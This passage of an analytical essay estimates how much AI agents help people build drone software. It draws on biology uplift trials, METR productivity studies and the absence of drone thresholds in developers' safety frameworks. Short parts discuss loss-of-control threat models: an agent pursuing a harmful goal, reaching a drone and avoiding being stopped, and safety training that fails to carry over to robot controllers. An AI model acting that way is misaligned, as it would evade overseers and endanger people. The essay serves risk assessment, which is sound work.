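It is tempting to reason backwards and conclude that an agent that nearly always fails alone can't be much help. An invented project with five steps shows why this is wrong. An amateur completes each of four steps 95% of the time, but manages to tune the position filter only 5% of the time. An agent tunes the filter 90% of the time, but completes each of the other steps only 30% of the time. If the steps are independent:

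| Who does the work | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur alone (H) | 0.95⁴ × 0.05 | 4% |
| Agent alone (A) | 0.3⁴ × 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Amateur, with the agent tuning the filter (T) | 0.95⁴ × 0.9 | 73% |

An agent that fails in more than 99% of its own runs raises the amateur's success rate by 69 percentage points, because it removes the one obstacle the amateur couldn't get past.

In Project Fetch, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to a robot dog on its own but helped a team connect much faster than people without AI.

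A capable agent can also give experienced engineers very little uplift, because their H is already high. It might still save them weeks of work, but a success rate doesn't measure that.

### Novices who did worse than their own AI

No one has measured r for drone software. Biology has better data, because researchers have tested people without AI, people with AI and AI alone on the same questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The AI group could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

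Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentages. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while experts without it scored 22.2%.

Yet the models often did better without the novices. Since T is at least r × A, r can be at most T ÷ A, which is the upper limit used in the table.

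| Test | Novices with AI (T) | Models alone (A) | T ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, handing the questions to a model worked at most about half the time. Some of the shortfall may come from participants choosing weaker models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices clearly improved on what the models did alone, although part of their lead may come from a few of them finding the questions posted online.

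Refusals don't seem to have been the main problem, since 89.6% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Choosing to delegate mattered more. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An r of 0.8 may therefore be too optimistic for first-time users, even for tasks done entirely on a screen.

The evidence on uplift also has a weakness. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 people who did the coding tasks to work with or without AI, but the ten who answered most of the other questions alternated between the two.

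### The same generation of models in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger randomised trial of physical laboratory work, with 153 novices and 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half of the novices could use only the internet. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusals should have been rare.

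Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

The partial results were more favourable. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and 68.8% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also ordered their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

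A model can't do physical laboratory work, so A is zero for this kind of work and the bound is uninformative. A drone project falls between the two biology studies. An agent can do all the programming, and a person who buys a finished drone has little physical work left, but a person who builds one from a kit is closer to the novices in the laboratory. Bad results are also easier to recognise with drones, because a collision with a wall is immediately obvious.

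### Experienced programmers who got slower

Professional drone engineers are more like the participants in a third trial than like novices. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 real tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

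Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They could choose whether to use AI when it was allowed, so in principle they could have ignored it and lost no time. The option to delegate can therefore still slow people down if they misjudge when to use it.

The bound would have been useless here, because these programmers could finish nearly all such tasks without help. A was also hard to measure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, on 18 tasks from two of the same projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was usable as it was, because of missing documentation, too few tests or untidy code. A was therefore either 38% or about zero, depending on the standard. A drone company would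 also have to decide whether to count all code that flies the drone successfully or only code that its engineers can also maintain.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair an average agent submission, while the original programmers took 78 minutes to do an average task from scratch. Delegating and then repairing should therefore have saved time. But METR's reviewers could compare the agent's code with a finished human solution, whereas a programmer doing the task has to work out what is wrong. That extra work may partly explain why AI slowed the programmers down.

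These models are now far out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, when many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although the data couldn't rule out a small slowdown in either group. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the participants didn't submit some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

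Estimates without random assignment are higher still. METR (2026) used a model to judge 5,305 transcripts of seven employees working with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The first estimate depends on assumptions about how long the work would have taken by hand, and the second on assumptions about the quality of the extra code. Even so, they are good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to a drone engineer today.

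### A team can beat people and still lose to the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

This is a different comparison from uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues measured T minus the larger of H and A. In the office example, if people with AI succeeded 50% of the time, their uplift would be 40 percentage points (0.5 − 0.1), but they would still be 10 points behind the agent alone (0.5 − 0.6). Teams in the experiments did generally beat people working alone, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?*

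Teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. This fits the result for biology novices, who often made a stronger model's results worse. The pattern also suggests that people will add less to drone projects as agents improve. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many involved single decisions, such as spotting a fake video. Teams did relatively better at creating content, which is closer to writing software, so the average of −0.23 is not a sound basis for predicting how a drone team would do.

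### What it means to beat a human-AI baseline

An agent that beats Drone-Bench's human-AI baseline has passed one test, but how much it would help human builders remains unknown. Anthropic and Andon Labs say the baseline represents neither what people could do unaided nor the best that people and AI could do together.

Suppose a team using coding agents writes software that completes 80% of missions, and an agent working on its own writes software that completes 85%. Without AI, the team's software might have completed 75% or 5% of missions, so the coding agents could have added 5 or 75 percentage points. The agent's lead over the team would be the same in both cases.

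The team that set the baseline could now hand the job to the winning agent, and for AI experts r is probably close to 1. Their success rate with current tools should therefore be at least about 85%, so the old 80% is out of date as an estimate of T today.

Measuring H would require another group that works without AI. Such a group is becoming hard to recruit among professionals, as METR found when programmers turned down its study. With professionals, the only practical experiment may soon be to compare a new model with an older one. Amateurs who have never used a coding agent are easier to find, and their H matters more for assessing misuse.

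### Misuse by people or action by the AI

The biology trials measure uplift because they start from a person with bad intentions and too little skill.

For drones, Holder puts more weight on AI systems that act on their own, and thinks the debate about uplift is largely over because models already help so much. A developer at Andon Labs likewise worries more about loss of control than about misuse, so cares less about whether American or Chinese models are ahead.

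Holder worries less about misuse because one drone can do only limited harm and a determined person could have managed without AI. Both reasons are weaker for large numbers of drones. Holder also expects vision-language-action models to let an operator command a swarm in plain language, without retraining for each new target. One person with a thousand drones is a much more serious threat than one person with a quadcopter, and in 2022 the code for a simple controller would not have been enough to command that many.

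The worry about loss of control also needs more evidence than an agent's score. A high score shows that an agent could write the software if somebody asked. To cause harm by itself, the agent would also have to pursue a harmful goal, get access to a drone and avoid being stopped. Drone benchmarks test none of this. However, Holder cites research suggesting that a model's safety training often fails to carry over when developers turn it into a robot controller, which is a problem whether the harmful instruction comes from a person or another AI.

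Both sides should want to know A first. An agent that can reliably do the whole job is a precondition for the threat that worries Holder, and the bound implies that such an agent would also help amateurs. Next, people concerned about misuse would want to measure r and H, especially among people with bad intentions, while those concerned about loss of control would want to measure how the agent behaves when nobody has asked it to fly anything.

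### No threshold for drones

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model has them. None of the three largest developers appears to have a threshold for drone software, either for a model that helps human builders or for an agent that works alone.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the clearest case. Version 3.1, from April, covers misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also covers AI research and misalignment. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk and uses its other safety practices to address risks outside the framework.

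Anthropic tests AI capabilities related to drones and other conventional weapons, as Project Pilot and its 2026 report on the subject show, but a high score doesn't seem to trigger any particular safeguard under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's public list of changes to the policy discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for drones or other conventional weapons. That list runs only to May, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July.

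OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. It also lists research categories, which could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Astra passed Drone-Bench the next month, but the framework had no threshold for drone capabilities.

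The omission is defensible for a single drone. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which one quadcopter can't cause. The omission is harder to defend for swarms, so a sensible threshold might depend on how many drones one person or agent could operate, rather than whether an agent can make one drone follow somebody around an office.

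### Which decisions need which test

| Decision | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let an agent's flight software fly without an engineer's review | Agent alone | No person is there to rescue a bad run |
| Buy an AI tool for experienced drone engineers | Uplift, in hours saved | H is already high, so A reveals little |
| Add safeguards against misuse by amateurs | Agent alone first, then uplift if it scores low | A high A implies uplift, but a low A doesn't rule it out |
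| Judge whether an AI could misuse a drone by itself | Agent alone, plus tests of whether it would try | There is no human builder to help |
| Move an engineer from the project to other work | Both, on the same task | The answer depends on T − A, what the person adds |
| Publish a model's weights | Both | The developer can't take them back |

T − A can be negative, as it often was for the biology novices, but that alone is a poor reason to remove a person from a drone project. A reviewer who slightly lowers the number of completed missions may also prevent a crash that injures someone, so the comparison should count serious accidents separately.

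METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmarks to test each model in between. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

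The bound can connect the two kinds of test for drones. An occasional trial could measure H and r by having one group of amateurs work without AI and another hand everything to an agent. If the trial gave H = 0.1 and r = 0.7, and a model released six months later had A = 0.9, uplift from the new model would be at least 0.53. The estimate would need regular checks, since better interfaces can raise r and stricter safeguards can lower it. It would also be too rough for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. METR's schedule relies on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.
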